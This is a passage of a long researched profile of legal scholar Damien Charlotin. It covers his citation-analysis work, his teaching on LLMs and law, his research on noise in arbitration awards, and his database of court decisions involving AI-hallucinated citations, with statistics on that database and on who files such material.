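# Damien Charlotin: career, publications and views on AI and law

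## International law, arbitration reporting and research on citations, to 2021

Damien Charlotin is a French legal researcher who teaches and writes about artificial intelligence and law at HEC Paris, a business school, and Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Lawyers and journalists know him mainly for a public database, begun in April 2025, of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. A hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as real, such as a court case that does not exist. It typically comes from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. In court filings, the invented item is often an authority, meaning a past decision or scholarly text cited to support a legal argument. Before starting the database, Charlotin spent years counting real authorities, most of which he found in disputes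 between states and in investment arbitration, where a foreign investor brings a claim against a state before a panel of arbitrators, usually under a treaty.

Charlotin was able to do the counting because he could program. The ABA Journal profile *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes him as a self-proclaimed geek who grew up in Brittany playing video games and learning to code.

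### Law firm, newsroom, doctorate

Charlotin's CV lists jobs but no degrees. The first law firm it lists is Allen & Overy, an international firm where he interned from January to June 2015 and again from April to August 2016. He worked in the litigation and arbitration department, doing legal research and drafting written submissions and law articles. By September 2016 he was at the University of Cambridge's law faculty. He submitted his doctoral thesis from Corpus Christi College in June 2020, though the university's repository dates it 2021.

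In December 2016 he also began writing for Investment Arbitration Reporter, a specialist news service. Charlotin describes the job as summarising awards (arbitrators' decisions), analysing changes in investment treaty law and investigating new cases. He also took charge of the service's new data products, including a "Virtual Casebook". He counted more than 750 pieces by 2022 and later more than 1,400.

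Some of this reporting gave readers their only access to a document. In December 2017, Charlotin and a co-author described a dispute between a Kuwaiti company and Jordan in which the arbitrators had split over whether to stop Jordan from enforcing a tax debt. The dissent by one arbitrator, Marcelo Kohen, was not available online, so Charlotin cited the news article for it in his thesis.

### The first citation studies

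Citation analysis is the statistical study of who cites what, how often and in what context. Charlotin first worked in the field with Wolfgang Alschner, then at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. According to Alschner's list of talks, they presented their work at a workshop there on 20 May 2016, during Charlotin's second internship. They posted the paper that September, and the *European Journal of International Law* published it in 2018.

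*The Growing Complexity of the International Court of Justice's Self-Citation Network* (Alschner and Charlotin, 2016) examines how the United Nations' main court, which settles disputes between states, cites its own decisions and those of its predecessor. Using software, Alschner and Charlotin found 1,865 such citations between 1948 and 2013. The Court cited more often over time and drew on a wider range of precedents.

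They give two reasons for the growth. In classic areas of international law, the Court relied on its "settled jurisprudence" to show that it was expert and predictable at a time when other tribunals were competing with it. The states before it also increasingly built their arguments around precedent, which spread citations to new subjects. Most citations served to affect the outcome, and few were ceremonial. They see this as an achievement for the institution but also a barrier, because a state now has to master more case law before it can argue well.

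Other researchers examined the same years and reached a more reserved conclusion. They found, in work published by Carnegie Mellon University, that a system of precedent seems to be evolving at the Court but remains far weaker than at the US Supreme Court. The two results are compatible, since precedent can grow stronger at the Court and still be weak by comparison.

In 2017 Charlotin studied citations between courts to examine the place of investment awards and World Trade Organization (WTO) decisions in international law. Of about 75,000 citations, just over 3,000 (about 4 percent) were from one court or tribunal to another, according to *Scholarship*, his annotated list of publications. International lawyers had long argued over whether their field was breaking up into separate parts, and the low share suggests that tribunals work mostly in isolation from one another. It does not settle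 the question, because a tribunal can follow another's reasoning without citing it. The study also led Charlotin to treat human rights and criminal courts as largely self-contained systems, which is one reason he later left them out of his thesis.

In a 2019 article, Charlotin studied the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in 1981 to deal with claims that followed the Iranian Revolution. The tribunal went on to decide hundreds of cases, and critics had long charged that the members each government appointed behaved politically. Charlotin analysed the tribunal's whole output as a dataset to examine that charge and the members' habit of writing dissents. He concluded that the tribunal's work remained relevant to current debates on international disputes. He spent a few months obtaining access to the tribunal's online database, then found that the commercial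 service Westlaw had more complete data.

In the other 2019 study, Charlotin examined who writes arbitral decisions. Parties choose arbitrators for their personal judgement, but tribunals also employ secretaries and assistants whose part in the drafting outsiders cannot see. Charlotin tried to detect their contributions with stylometry, which compares measurable habits of style, such as the frequency of common words, across texts. He had already used it in a 2018 blog analysis, which he called tentative, to study the WTO secretariat's role in drafting WTO reports. In the 2019 chapter he combined it with network analysis and pattern searches, and checked claims that ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, streamlines the language of awards. According to Charlotin, these methods reveal hidden drafting practices. A stylistic match is evidence of who wrote a passage, but a secretary may write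 up reasoning that the arbitrators had already settled.

### Building the thesis dataset

The thesis, *“Authorities” in International Dispute Settlement* (2020), applied these methods on a much larger scale. In the first two years of the doctorate, Charlotin assembled more than 7,100 documents from five international courts and tribunals. They cite 8,739 distinct authorities more than 180,000 times (rounded up to nearly 200,000 in his later abstract). The decisions and individual opinions alone run to around 110 million words, which he calculated would take one person a year and seven months to read without pause.

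Charlotin first used scripts in the programming language Python to download the decisions, along with details such as dates and judges' names. He then converted the files into a format that marks each paragraph, footnote and heading. This let him separate a tribunal's own reasoning from its summary of the parties' arguments, so that he would not count a lawyer's citation as a judge's.

Charlotin searched for citations of precedents using regular expressions, which are search patterns that can match varied wording. Each case had several patterns, to catch shortened or alternative names. A script first searched each whole document for the earlier cases it cited, then searched its paragraphs for only those cases. Where one dispute had produced several documents, he used further rules based on dates, names and keywords to determine whether a citation referred to the ruling on jurisdiction, the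 ruling on the merits or one judge's opinion. He left out citations within the same case or between related cases, since these mostly refer to what a tribunal did earlier.

Citations to scholarship were harder to find, because no list exists of every book and article a lawyer might cite. The script looked for known authors' surnames, or for any text between a proper name and a year. It displayed unfamiliar passages on the screen, and Charlotin coded each by hand as a new work, a variant of a known one or a false match. The list of known authors grew with each document, so he ran the whole set several times. He thought the method probably still missed some works, though less than 10 percent of them.

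He built a network from these citations, with documents as the points and citations as the links between them. His main measure was PageRank, the algorithm that originally ranked Google's search results. It estimates how likely a reader is to arrive at a given document by opening a decision at random, following one of its citations to another decision, and repeating the process. A citation therefore counts for more when it comes from a decision that others cite heavily. In his thesis, Charlotin treated the score as a shortcut for an authority's "authoritativeness", and he checked that other measures did not contradict it.

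He also wanted to know what tribunals were discussing when they cited. He used topic-analysis software to group words that tend to occur together into 150 clusters, from which he labelled 91 distinct topics by hand. He ran the software only on passages with a citation and the paragraphs on either side, to keep the facts of each case from outweighing the law in the results.

### Why lawyers cite what they cite

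International law has no general rule that a court must follow earlier decisions, but judges cite them anyway. Charlotin thinks the usual explanation, that judges find their reasoning persuasive, is at best incomplete. If only the reasoning mattered, a judge could set it out directly and skip the citation, which takes effort to find and gives opponents something to attack. Lawyers would also have little reason to argue over whether a passage in an old judgment was necessary to its outcome, because that doesn't affect whether the passage's reasoning is sound.

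He also suspects that defenders of the usual account change what they mean by "persuasive". They begin with the narrow sense of well reasoned, but when pressed, they widen it to include the author's reputation or the care that went into the decision, which concedes his point.

In 2020, Charlotin wrote that citing any source, whatever its quality, can strengthen an argument "by the sheer fact that it cites something", and that a reader might not take the trouble to check what the cited authority stands for. He was writing about genuine sources, but an invented source can also persuade readers who don't check it.

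The figures give the argument some support. Courts strongly prefer precedents to scholarship, even though scholars write in general terms and a precedent is tied to the facts of one dispute. The table shows each collection's size, excluding pleadings filed as separate documents, and the share of citations that go to scholarship.

| Forum | Disputes | Documents | In decisions | In individual opinions | In pleadings |
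| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Court of Justice | 159 | 1,538 | 1% | 32% | 30% |
| Investment tribunals | 492 | 1,117 | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Law of the Sea tribunal | 25 | 242 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| Iran-US Claims Tribunal | 658 | 1,372 | 7% | 25% | 6% |
| WTO | 199 | 426 | 1% | n/a | 2% |

At the International Court of Justice, parties and individual judges cite scholars freely, but the Court as a whole almost never does. This is more likely because the Court has views about which sources look proper in a judgment than because judges find the same books less persuasive when they write together.

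Charlotin argues that an author's name also affects how often a work is cited. Seven opinions by Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the Court in the 1950s, drew 71 citations in the dataset, and his 21 scholarly works drew more than 350. Charlotin reasons that if prestige were irrelevant, citations would be spread more or less at random among judges of similar quality. But if Lauterpacht reasoned better than his colleagues, these figures are consistent with the usual account.

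The evidence on language is harder to dismiss. Among investment decisions cited at least once, those not originally in English drew only about a third as many citations as those that were. Charlotin's best example is a pair of cases against Morocco, *Consortium RFCC* and *Salini*. The same three arbitrators decided both in July 2001, fifteen days apart, and made identical findings on what counts as an "investment". Only *Salini*, the later case, gave its name to a test that investment lawyers now use routinely. It had appeared in English translation by 2003, while *Consortium RFCC* never did. This is close to a natural experiment, but Charlotin notes that *Salini*'s translator was a leading figure in the field and may have contributed to its success. Someone who thinks decisions are cited because they are persuasive could also reply that people must be able to read a decision before it can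 persuade them. That seems right, but it means that a decision's content does not explain how often it is cited.

The findings contradicted several common beliefs. Unanimous judgments of the International Court of Justice were not consistently cited more than divided ones; judgments with fair but not overwhelming majorities were cited most. Neither the length of the pleadings nor the number of hearing days predicted a judgment's later influence. In investment arbitration, tribunals with frequently appointed members did not produce noticeably more influential awards, and awards that a committee later annulled scored about as well as unchallenged ones. This last result rests on 16 annulled awards, ten of them only partly annulled, so it is weak evidence.

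Older decisions have more citations, but they have also had more time to be cited. Charlotin therefore divided each decision's citations by the number of later documents from the same court that could have cited it. The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment, with 289 citations and 2,223 later documents, scores 0.13. On this measure, older decisions no longer have an advantage, and newer ones do slightly better at three of the five forums. The relationship between age and score is weak, with age accounting for about a fifth of the variation at the International Court of Justice.

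He also found that, on average, parties who cited more authorities than their opponents seemed to win more often. The extra citations may not be why they won, since a party with a strong case has more authorities to cite and a party with more money can pay more people to find them.

### What a citation cannot show

Critics of citation analysis object that people cite for too many different reasons for the totals to mean much. Charlotin mostly agreed that the reasons vary. Some citations are ornamental, and a clerk or junior lawyer copied others from another document. The works that most deeply shape a judge's thinking may go uncited because everyone knows them. His scripts also counted a citation that rejects a precedent the same as one that follows it. He did not think this distorted the results much, and pointed to an earlier hand count by the scholar Nathan Miller, in which only 11 of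 184 citations between tribunals distinguished or contradicted the source.

Charlotin defends the thesis mainly by narrowing its claim. He describes averages over many thousands of citations and does not try to explain what moved a particular judge in a particular case. Idiosyncrasies and errors should average out in a set this large, provided they are random.

There is some reason to doubt that proviso. The missing material is not a random sample, since Charlotin had complete pleadings only for the International Court of Justice and the Law of the Sea tribunal. A high PageRank score also doesn't explain why lawyers keep citing a decision. Charlotin makes a good case in the thesis that factors other than reasoning influence citations, but a weaker case about how much each of them contributes.

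### Adviser and tribunal secretary

In September 2020, three months after submitting his thesis, Charlotin began an independent practice alongside his reporting. He advises on public international law and commercial arbitration, and serves as a tribunal secretary, helping arbitrators run cases and manage documents. Practitioners disagree about how much a secretary may properly draft, and the year before he began this practice, Charlotin had used stylometry to try to detect the role of secretaries, among others. He also assists Makane Moïse Mbengue, a professor at the University of Geneva whose writing on precedent he had cited in his thesis. In December 2021 he also began teaching at a university.

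## Teaching and writing on AI and law, 2022 to early 2025

According to Robert, the citation data from Charlotin's thesis led him to teach legal data analysis, which he describes as essentially coding for lawyers. Charlotin's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a lecturer at HEC Paris and Sciences Po from January 2022 and as a senior research fellow at HEC Paris from January 2023. As a fellow he works on AI and law, and the blog eDiscovery Today reported that by June 2025 he was directing research teams on LLM projects at the school's Smart Law Hub. According to *Legal Data Analysis*, Queen Mary University of London's page for a London version of his course, he also leads a project to fine-tune LLMs (train existing models further) on French legal data.

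### Coding for lawyers

"Legal Data Analysis" assumes no knowledge of programming. In the first lesson, *Introduction to Python*, Charlotin asks students to think of the whole course as "expanding the uses of a calculator". They begin with 2+2 and soon move to text, because legal data is mostly text. They practise on a nonsense poem by Mervyn Peake, learning to split a line into words and rejoin it, to store items in lists, and to use sets (collections without duplicates) to check how much two groups of data overlap. A student could use these skills to find which precedents two judgments have in common.

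Charlotin also tells them that programming is mostly deterministic. The same input gives the same output, so the programmer has to be very precise. LLMs don't work this way, which is one reason he later needed a separate course on them.

The London version cost £2,000 for professionals. Participants were to learn to use LLMs while coding, then work in teams to collect, clean and analyse a large dataset relevant to a legal research question. Queen Mary has postponed the London version without setting new dates.

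Charlotin argued for these methods to practitioners in a 2022 book chapter with Alschner, "Data Mining, Text Analytics, and Investor-State Arbitration". They present text analytics as a complement to arbitration lawyers' reading of submissions, awards and treaties, since computers are bad at understanding text but very good at calculation. Software first turns documents into structured information, such as who cited what. A lawyer can then look up single items, combine them to find patterns, or use them to make forecasts.

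The forecasts are the weak point. *Data mining, text analytics and international commercial arbitration* (Wilinski and Durbas, 2022), the next chapter of the same book, applies the framework to disputes between companies, where most awards are confidential. The public ones come in different languages and under different rules. An arbitrator who signs an award may disagree with parts of its reasoning, or may think differently by the next case, so a model trained on past awards can misrepresent arbitrators' views. Better software does not solve these problems. By contrast, the limit that Alschner and Charlotin stressed, computers' poor understanding of text, began to look dated before the end of the year.

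### After ChatGPT

Charlotin introduced his students to OpenAI two days before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. "They had no idea what was coming," he told Robert, adding that no later class could show the same awe.

He posted his first paper on the subject, *Large Language Models and the Future of Law* (Charlotin 2023), nine months later. It introduces LLMs to lawyers and examines which areas of legal work stand to gain or lose as their use spreads. He concludes that lawyers will have to rethink their approach to the law, their role in it and their training. A French version, "Les LLMs et le Futur du Droit", came out in 2024 in a book on AI and the rule of law. The paper is best read as an early forecast, because its predictions depend on what the models can do, and in August 2023 lawyers had had less than a year to learn that.

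Charlotin first covered LLMs in a two-hour session of "Legal Data Analysis", then in a four-hour module that he gave at several institutions. He began teaching his 24-hour course, "Large Language Models and the Future of the Legal Profession", at Sciences Po in spring 2025, giving first-year master's students what he calls a very rough draft. He jokes in the first chapter that an LLM probably wrote a good part of it.

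The syllabus, *LLMs & The Future of the Legal Profession*, has ten chapters. After the introduction, Charlotin explains how software turns words into numbers it can compare, how LLMs work, and how users adapt them through further training or careful prompting. He then covers their shortcomings, including hallucinations, and the cost and geopolitics of building them. Three chapters cover legal careers, creative work and the justice system. In one, he describes the "centaur lawyer", who uses LLMs for speed but relies on human judgement for strategy. In the last chapter, he discusses whether AI will kill everyone.

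The first chapter, *Introduction*, has the most developed arguments. In it, Charlotin (2025) explains that an LLM repeatedly predicts the most probable next word. He compares this with the philosopher Leibniz's principle that everything has a sufficient reason. Each word an LLM produces has a reason, but a statistical one, so the text can be plausible without being true. Legal citations are prone to this error because they follow a fixed format that a model can fill in with a nonexistent case. Charlotin's example is *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert on misinformation used GPT-4o to help draft a declaration and ended up submitting fake citations.

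He also predicts that people will plant legal theories on enough websites for LLMs to learn them as fact. He calls this prompt injection, though the usual term for corrupting a model's training material is data poisoning.

In the chapter, Charlotin proposes a "gym membership" model of the law. A gym makes money because most members rarely come, and it would be overcrowded if they all did. Charlotin thinks courts similarly depend on most people not enforcing their legal rights, because suing is slow, expensive and intimidating. If LLMs make legal action cheap, courts may face more cases than they can handle. The same goes for public consultations on new laws, which work because usually only experts and interested parties respond.

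The consultation example is stronger than the lawsuit example because writing the comment is nearly all the work. A lawsuit also requires fees, evidence and months of attention, and an LLM reduces these much less. The obstacles that keep courts manageable stop good claims as well as bad ones. If a court would be overwhelmed by valid claims, it was already failing the people who never brought them.

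### Noise in arbitration awards

In these years Charlotin also worked on why decision-makers disagree. In *Noises Off* (2022), Charlotin, Leonor Díaz-Córdova, a former counsel at the London Court of International Arbitration, and the arbitrator Lucy Greenwood argue that arbitration awards vary more than the differences between cases can justify. They take the term "noise" from a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use it for unwanted variation among judgments that should agree. Noise scatters decisions, unlike bias, which pushes them in one direction. People tend to miss noise and look for bias instead, because noise cannot be seen in a single decision.

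The usual way to measure noise is to give several professionals the same case. Charlotin and his co-authors compared real awards instead, so they needed an issue that shouldn't depend much on the facts of each dispute. They chose the interest that tribunals added to damages in 20 awards against Spain and Italy over cuts to renewable energy subsidies. The cases involved the same treaty and period, and some of the same arbitrators.

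Three tribunals set a rate of 2.07 percent and two set 1.5 percent. The other fifteen each chose a different rate. Even tribunals that agreed on the rate chose different start dates for it, in one pair more than two years apart. In *NextEra v. Spain*, the arbitrators had decided to use the rate on five-year Spanish government bonds at the date of their award. By then that rate had fallen to about zero, so they used the 0.234 percent from two months earlier.

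Small differences in interest rates matter because states can take decades to pay. With yearly compounding, 100 euros grows to about 185 in thirty years at 2.07 percent, and to about 107 at 0.234 percent. Charlotin and colleagues projected that some awards would double or triple over that time and that others would shrink if market rates stayed below zero. European rates rose in 2022, so the projected shrinkage no longer applied, but the gap between fixed rates did not change.

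Their other example is Venezuela. To value a business there, a tribunal discounts its future earnings, partly for the risk of operating in that country. Tribunals have put this country risk premium at between 4 and 14.75 percent. One valuation expert estimated that a premium of 1.5 percent cuts a company's value by about 20 percent, and one of 14.75 percent by about 70 percent. The arbitrators in *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela* explained the range by saying that the businesses differed. Charlotin and his co-authors reply that this could justify different overall discount rates, but that the country risk premium should depend on Venezuela, not on the business.

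They don't accuse any tribunal of getting its case wrong. The spread between awards can be a problem even though each award may be defensible, just as people in the same position shouldn't serve very different prison terms even though no single sentence is correct for a crime. This argument is convincing for interest rates. It is less clear how much of the spread comes from the arbitrators, because the parties' lawyers and experts also put different figures and arguments to each tribunal. Only an experiment that gave different arbitrators identical files could separate the two effects.

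Charlotin and his co-authors propose modest remedies. Parties should choose arbitrators for their skill in deciding and give less weight to status. Tribunals should break a decision into separate assessments and collect each member's opinion before they discuss the case. Publishing more awards would also help, since arbitrators would have to explain why they departed from earlier ones. Charlotin and his co-authors want to keep arbitration flexible, and they accept that some noise will remain.

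### Whether to keep disagreement

Charlotin's "Automated Variance in Legal Decision-Making", a short 2024 paper in a computer science series, is the last entry on his publication list. In it he calls noise, or variance in legal decisions, deplorable in individual cases but suggests that it may be useful to the legal system as a whole. Disagreement among judges may reveal that a rule fits badly with the situations it now covers, and it creates pressure to fix the rule. He then considers whether automated systems should suppress this variance or reproduce it.

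An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a court must reject appeals filed after 30 days unless the delay is "excusable", a rule that dates from the time of paper filing. A hundred people miss the deadline because they forgot, and judges reject 95 of their appeals. Another hundred miss it because the court's website was down, and judges reject 55. If two judges picked at random decide the same appeal from the first group, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 10 percent. For an appeal from the second group, it is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 50 percent.

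The 55 people who lost because of the website have good reason to complain. But the even split also shows lawmakers and higher courts where to fix the rule, since nobody wrote it with websites in mind. They can add an exception for outages, which should end most of the disagreement.

If a system that always gives the most common human answer replaced the judges, it would reject all 200 appeals. The results would be perfectly consistent, the two groups would look identical in the statistics, and the evidence of a bad fit would be gone. Losing that evidence is a drawback of suppressing variance, and it would be easy to overlook because consistency looks like an improvement.

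Reproducing the variance is harder to defend. The system could accept 45 of the website appeals at random, which would preserve the statistics. But the human split was informative because some judges had looked at the outage and thought it a good excuse. A random draw would only repeat the old figures, even if judges' opinions had since changed.

Charlotin's other argument comes from machine learning, where some randomness helps a system avoid settling on a poor solution just because it found that one first. Law can get stuck in a similar way when courts keep following an early precedent. Emmanuel Gaillard made a similar point in his 2018 lecture *Myth of Harmony in International Arbitration*, saying that a legal system needs some chaos to evolve, at least until AI replaces the judges, a prospect he found scary. But courts, unlike machine-learning systems, seldom get a score for each attempt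 that shows which did better. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial, for example, never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

The main objection to deliberate variance is the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Two people with the same website outage would get different results because of a random number. Human judges violate the principle too. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology describes research by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett in which judges gave widely varying sentences for identical cases. But unlike a lottery, a human judge can give a reason that the loser can challenge on appeal. Charlotin's defence therefore depends on later benefits to other people. That might be acceptable for a small fine that a court can refund, but hardly for a prison sentence.

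Much of the variation among human judges also reflects who the judges are rather than what the rules are, as when one judge is harsher than another in every kind of case. Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* (2025) used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live to challenge the assumption that judges are neutral and apply the law uniformly. To learn about a rule, one has to find the cases where disagreement is unusually high.

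In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers at Duke University trained a separate model on each judge's bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. Small formulas captured most of what the judges did, but in some cases the judges differed substantially and treated similar defendants unequally. The researchers propose using such cases to decide where to look more closely. An automated court system could do something similar without a lottery by giving every outage case the same answer and reporting how evenly human judges had split on the question.

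"Noises Off" and "Automated Variance" therefore conflict less than they seem to. In 2022, Charlotin and his co-authors themselves used variance as a diagnostic tool, inferring from the scattered interest rates that tribunals had no settled rule for choosing one. Their proposal to collect each arbitrator's opinion before discussion would also record disagreement while giving the parties a single result. The two papers conflict only if a system varies its outcomes on purpose. Such a system would treat litigants in the way "Noises Off" condemns in its prison-sentence comparison, and on that point the earlier paper has the better argument.

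## The database of AI-fabricated citations, from April 2025

In April 2025, Charlotin was teaching the limits of LLMs in legal work when he realised how little data there was on hallucinations. He told Robert that he "wanted to be sure that hallucinations were actually an issue" and, if they were, to find out how big. He began collecting court decisions that dealt with them and put the list on his website.

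For his thesis, he had downloaded the documents and searched them for citations. He couldn't do that for the database, because nobody has a worldwide collection of court filings. Instead he counts decisions in which a judge discusses AI-fabricated citations, so the database normally leaves out those that courts don't notice or don't mention.

### What counts as a case

Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches, and automated extraction and tagging. When he had listed 979 cases, the 50 most recent entries covered two weeks of January 2026, and ten of them credited the same contributor, Jesse Schaefer. The list's coverage therefore depends partly on where a few contributors look.

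Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this "a judgment call on my part".

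Judges are usually surer that a citation is fake than that AI produced it, because they can look up a case and find nothing but rarely see what software the writer used. Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 42 of those 50 January entries, "Unidentified" in six, and ChatGPT in two. A few of the fakes may have come from a source other than AI, such as a website or another person's brief.

The database is less strict than early readers thought. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) stressed that it held confirmed cases of lawyers "caught in the act", but many of the people involved are not lawyers. Most entries do rest on a court's finding, though some don't clearly meet that standard. One concerns a 2023 incident in Manchester that Charlotin took from a legal newspaper, noting that there may have been no formal decision. In *Mendez v. City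 of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a litigant without a lawyer but did not establish whether the brief contained hallucinations. That entry rests instead on Charlotin's own reference checker, PelAIkan, which flagged at least two and may well be right.

Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the tool, the errors, the outcome and any monetary penalty, often with a short summary. Charlotin sorts most errors under three labels. "Fabricated" means an invented source, "False Quotes" means invented words attributed to a source, and "Misrepresented" means a real source cited for something it does not say. A less common label covers decisions that a later court has overturned. According to MPR News' *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025), he told NPR that misrepresentation is harder to spot because the name and citation are correct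 and only the legal point is wrong. Anyone can download the data as a spreadsheet.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their response. They later explained that their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. The response cited several decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written these copies, which contained more fake citations.

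On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. By Castel's account, he punished them for the original error, for failing to check their work, and for then defending the fakes when they should have corrected them.

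In the database's columns, Charlotin records the party as "Lawyer", the tool as ChatGPT, and the errors as ten fabricated cases, one false quote and seven misrepresented cases. His summary in the same entry mentions "at least six" nonexistent decisions. The federal appeals judge Jennifer Walker Elrod puts the number at seven in Elrod (2026), *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Charlotin may have reached ten by including fakes cited within the fake opinions, but he doesn't explain the figure. A total of the errors across the whole list is best treated as approximate.

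*Mata* was the first such case to become famous, but the database has four from earlier in 2023. In one, Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that came with a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT. Charlotin labels it a fabricated submission, which is a loose use of the term because fables are fiction.

Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an appendix, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, still loaded its full text and added links to the citations inside. They removed the text within days. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so to illustrate the danger.

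### The running total

Among early notices of the database, beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reported a total of 121 cases, and The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 across 12 countries. Charlotin added more than 30 cases in May 2025. The total then grew roughly eighteenfold in eighteen months.

| Date | Cases listed |
| --- | --- |
| Late May 2025 | about 120 |
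| 10 July 2025 | 206 |
| January 2026 | 719 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Judges began to cite the list. In *Fletcher*, decided on 18 February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit heard an appeal over sanctions against a lawyer and his firm. A trial judge had ordered them to pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees for suing without a minimal investigation of the client's claims. On appeal, a colleague at the firm filed a reply brief in which the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the errors involved real cases. For example, the brief said that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award that the decision had affirmed.

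The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and sent her further questions, including one about AI. She admitted to using it only after they asked, and said it had merely helped her organise her arguments. She also named the case databases she had relied on, but the judges checked the free ones and did not find the quotations. They ordered her to pay $2,500.

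Writing for the court, Elrod cited Charlotin's count of 239 American cases of AI hallucinations in lawyers' filings, which excludes those by self-represented litigants and judges. She concluded that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance of the risk and that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The total is good evidence for the first conclusion, since so many incidents gave lawyers ample warning, but weak evidence for the second, because a running total cannot fall unless Charlotin deletes entries.

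Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the spreadsheet in October 2026 and counted the American entries involving lawyers. It found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Some of the jump in 2025 may be because Charlotin only started looking that April and had to find older decisions afterwards. He probably did not miss enough of them to explain a rise from 14 to 207.

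### Whether the numbers fell in 2026

By November, Elrod's second conclusion seemed out of date. Charlotin's figures for 2026, as Robert reported them, were 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

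Charlotin counts court decisions, which come months after the filings, though Robert describes these as falling numbers of filings. The lawyer in *Fletcher* filed her brief about five months before the court sanctioned her. In the Colorado case that prompted the NPR report, two lawyers for MyPillow's chief executive submitted a filing with more than two dozen mistakes in February 2025, and the judge fined them that July. If decisions fell in the summer of 2026, the change in filings probably came in the winter or spring.

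Charlotin also keeps finding older decisions, so the latest quarters are always the least complete. His published totals suggest that he found roughly 175 of the decisions made by 17 May only after that date. Subtracting the four quarterly counts from the November total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Adding the first quarter's count, and a share of the second's in proportion to the time that had passed by 17 May, gives about 1,630. The list held only 1,455 cases on that date.

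If Charlotin was missing a similar number in November, nearly all from July onwards, the corrected pace since July would be about 4.6 decisions a day, slightly down from 5.1 in the first quarter and 4.8 in the second. This estimate assumes that decisions were spread evenly through the second quarter and that he finds new ones about as quickly as he did in the spring. If he has become faster, more of the fall is real. For now, the figures are better evidence that the number of decisions has levelled off than that it has dropped sharply.

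A real drop in decisions could also have more than one cause. Elrod observed that the problem now often involves false quotes or false statements of law attributed to real cases. These are harder to catch than invented cases because someone has to read the case, not just check that it exists. If AI tools are making fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, courts will catch a smaller share of them, and the count of decisions will fall faster than the number of errors.

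### Who files the material

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, used the database to find out which lawyers were filing hallucinated material. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), she downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those involving lawyers or paralegals. Of the 117 rows, two involved self-represented litigants and one was a duplicate, an error rate of under 3 percent, which is low for a list that one person maintains.

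Charlotin does not record the size of law firms, so Pfefferkorn read the court orders, identified the lawyers and looked up their firms. The remaining 114 cases involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including a family lawyer with four in thirty days.

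Lawyers for the plaintiff were responsible in 64 cases and lawyers for the defendant in 35, while 15 cases fitted neither category. A tool was named in only 34 cases, and ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them. Products from the established research companies also appeared, Westlaw's in six cases and Lexis's in three. A year later, Vaquill also found that ChatGPT or another GPT model accounted for about half of the entries with a named tool. AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that people who filed hallucinated material were most often using chatbots.

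The data can't show that small firms are more careless. As Pfefferkorn points out, small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally careful. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each produces. ChatGPT's lead is hard to interpret for the same reason, since the most popular tool will tend to produce the most errors. The gap between plaintiffs and defendants is more informative because nearly every lawsuit has one of each, but it may partly reflect firm size if defendants more often hire large firms.

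Pfefferkorn excluded self-represented litigants from her analysis but noted that they accounted for 160 American cases, more than lawyers did. Their share has barely changed. UNC Law Library put it at about 60 percent in June 2026, and Vaquill's October count of 885 out of 1,492 gives 59 percent, although the number of American entries had grown about fivefold since Pfefferkorn's download.

Other people use the list more casually. One online casebook on professional responsibility has students skim Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases Database* to see roughly how often courts sanction lawyers for misusing AI. Langham (2026) took all the statistics in a bar association article from it. The casebook exercise could mislead students because not every entry involves a sanction. Many courts only issue a warning, and the spreadsheet marks a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries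 involving lawyers. Where those entries give a dollar figure, the median is $3,000, counting both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

### What the list misses

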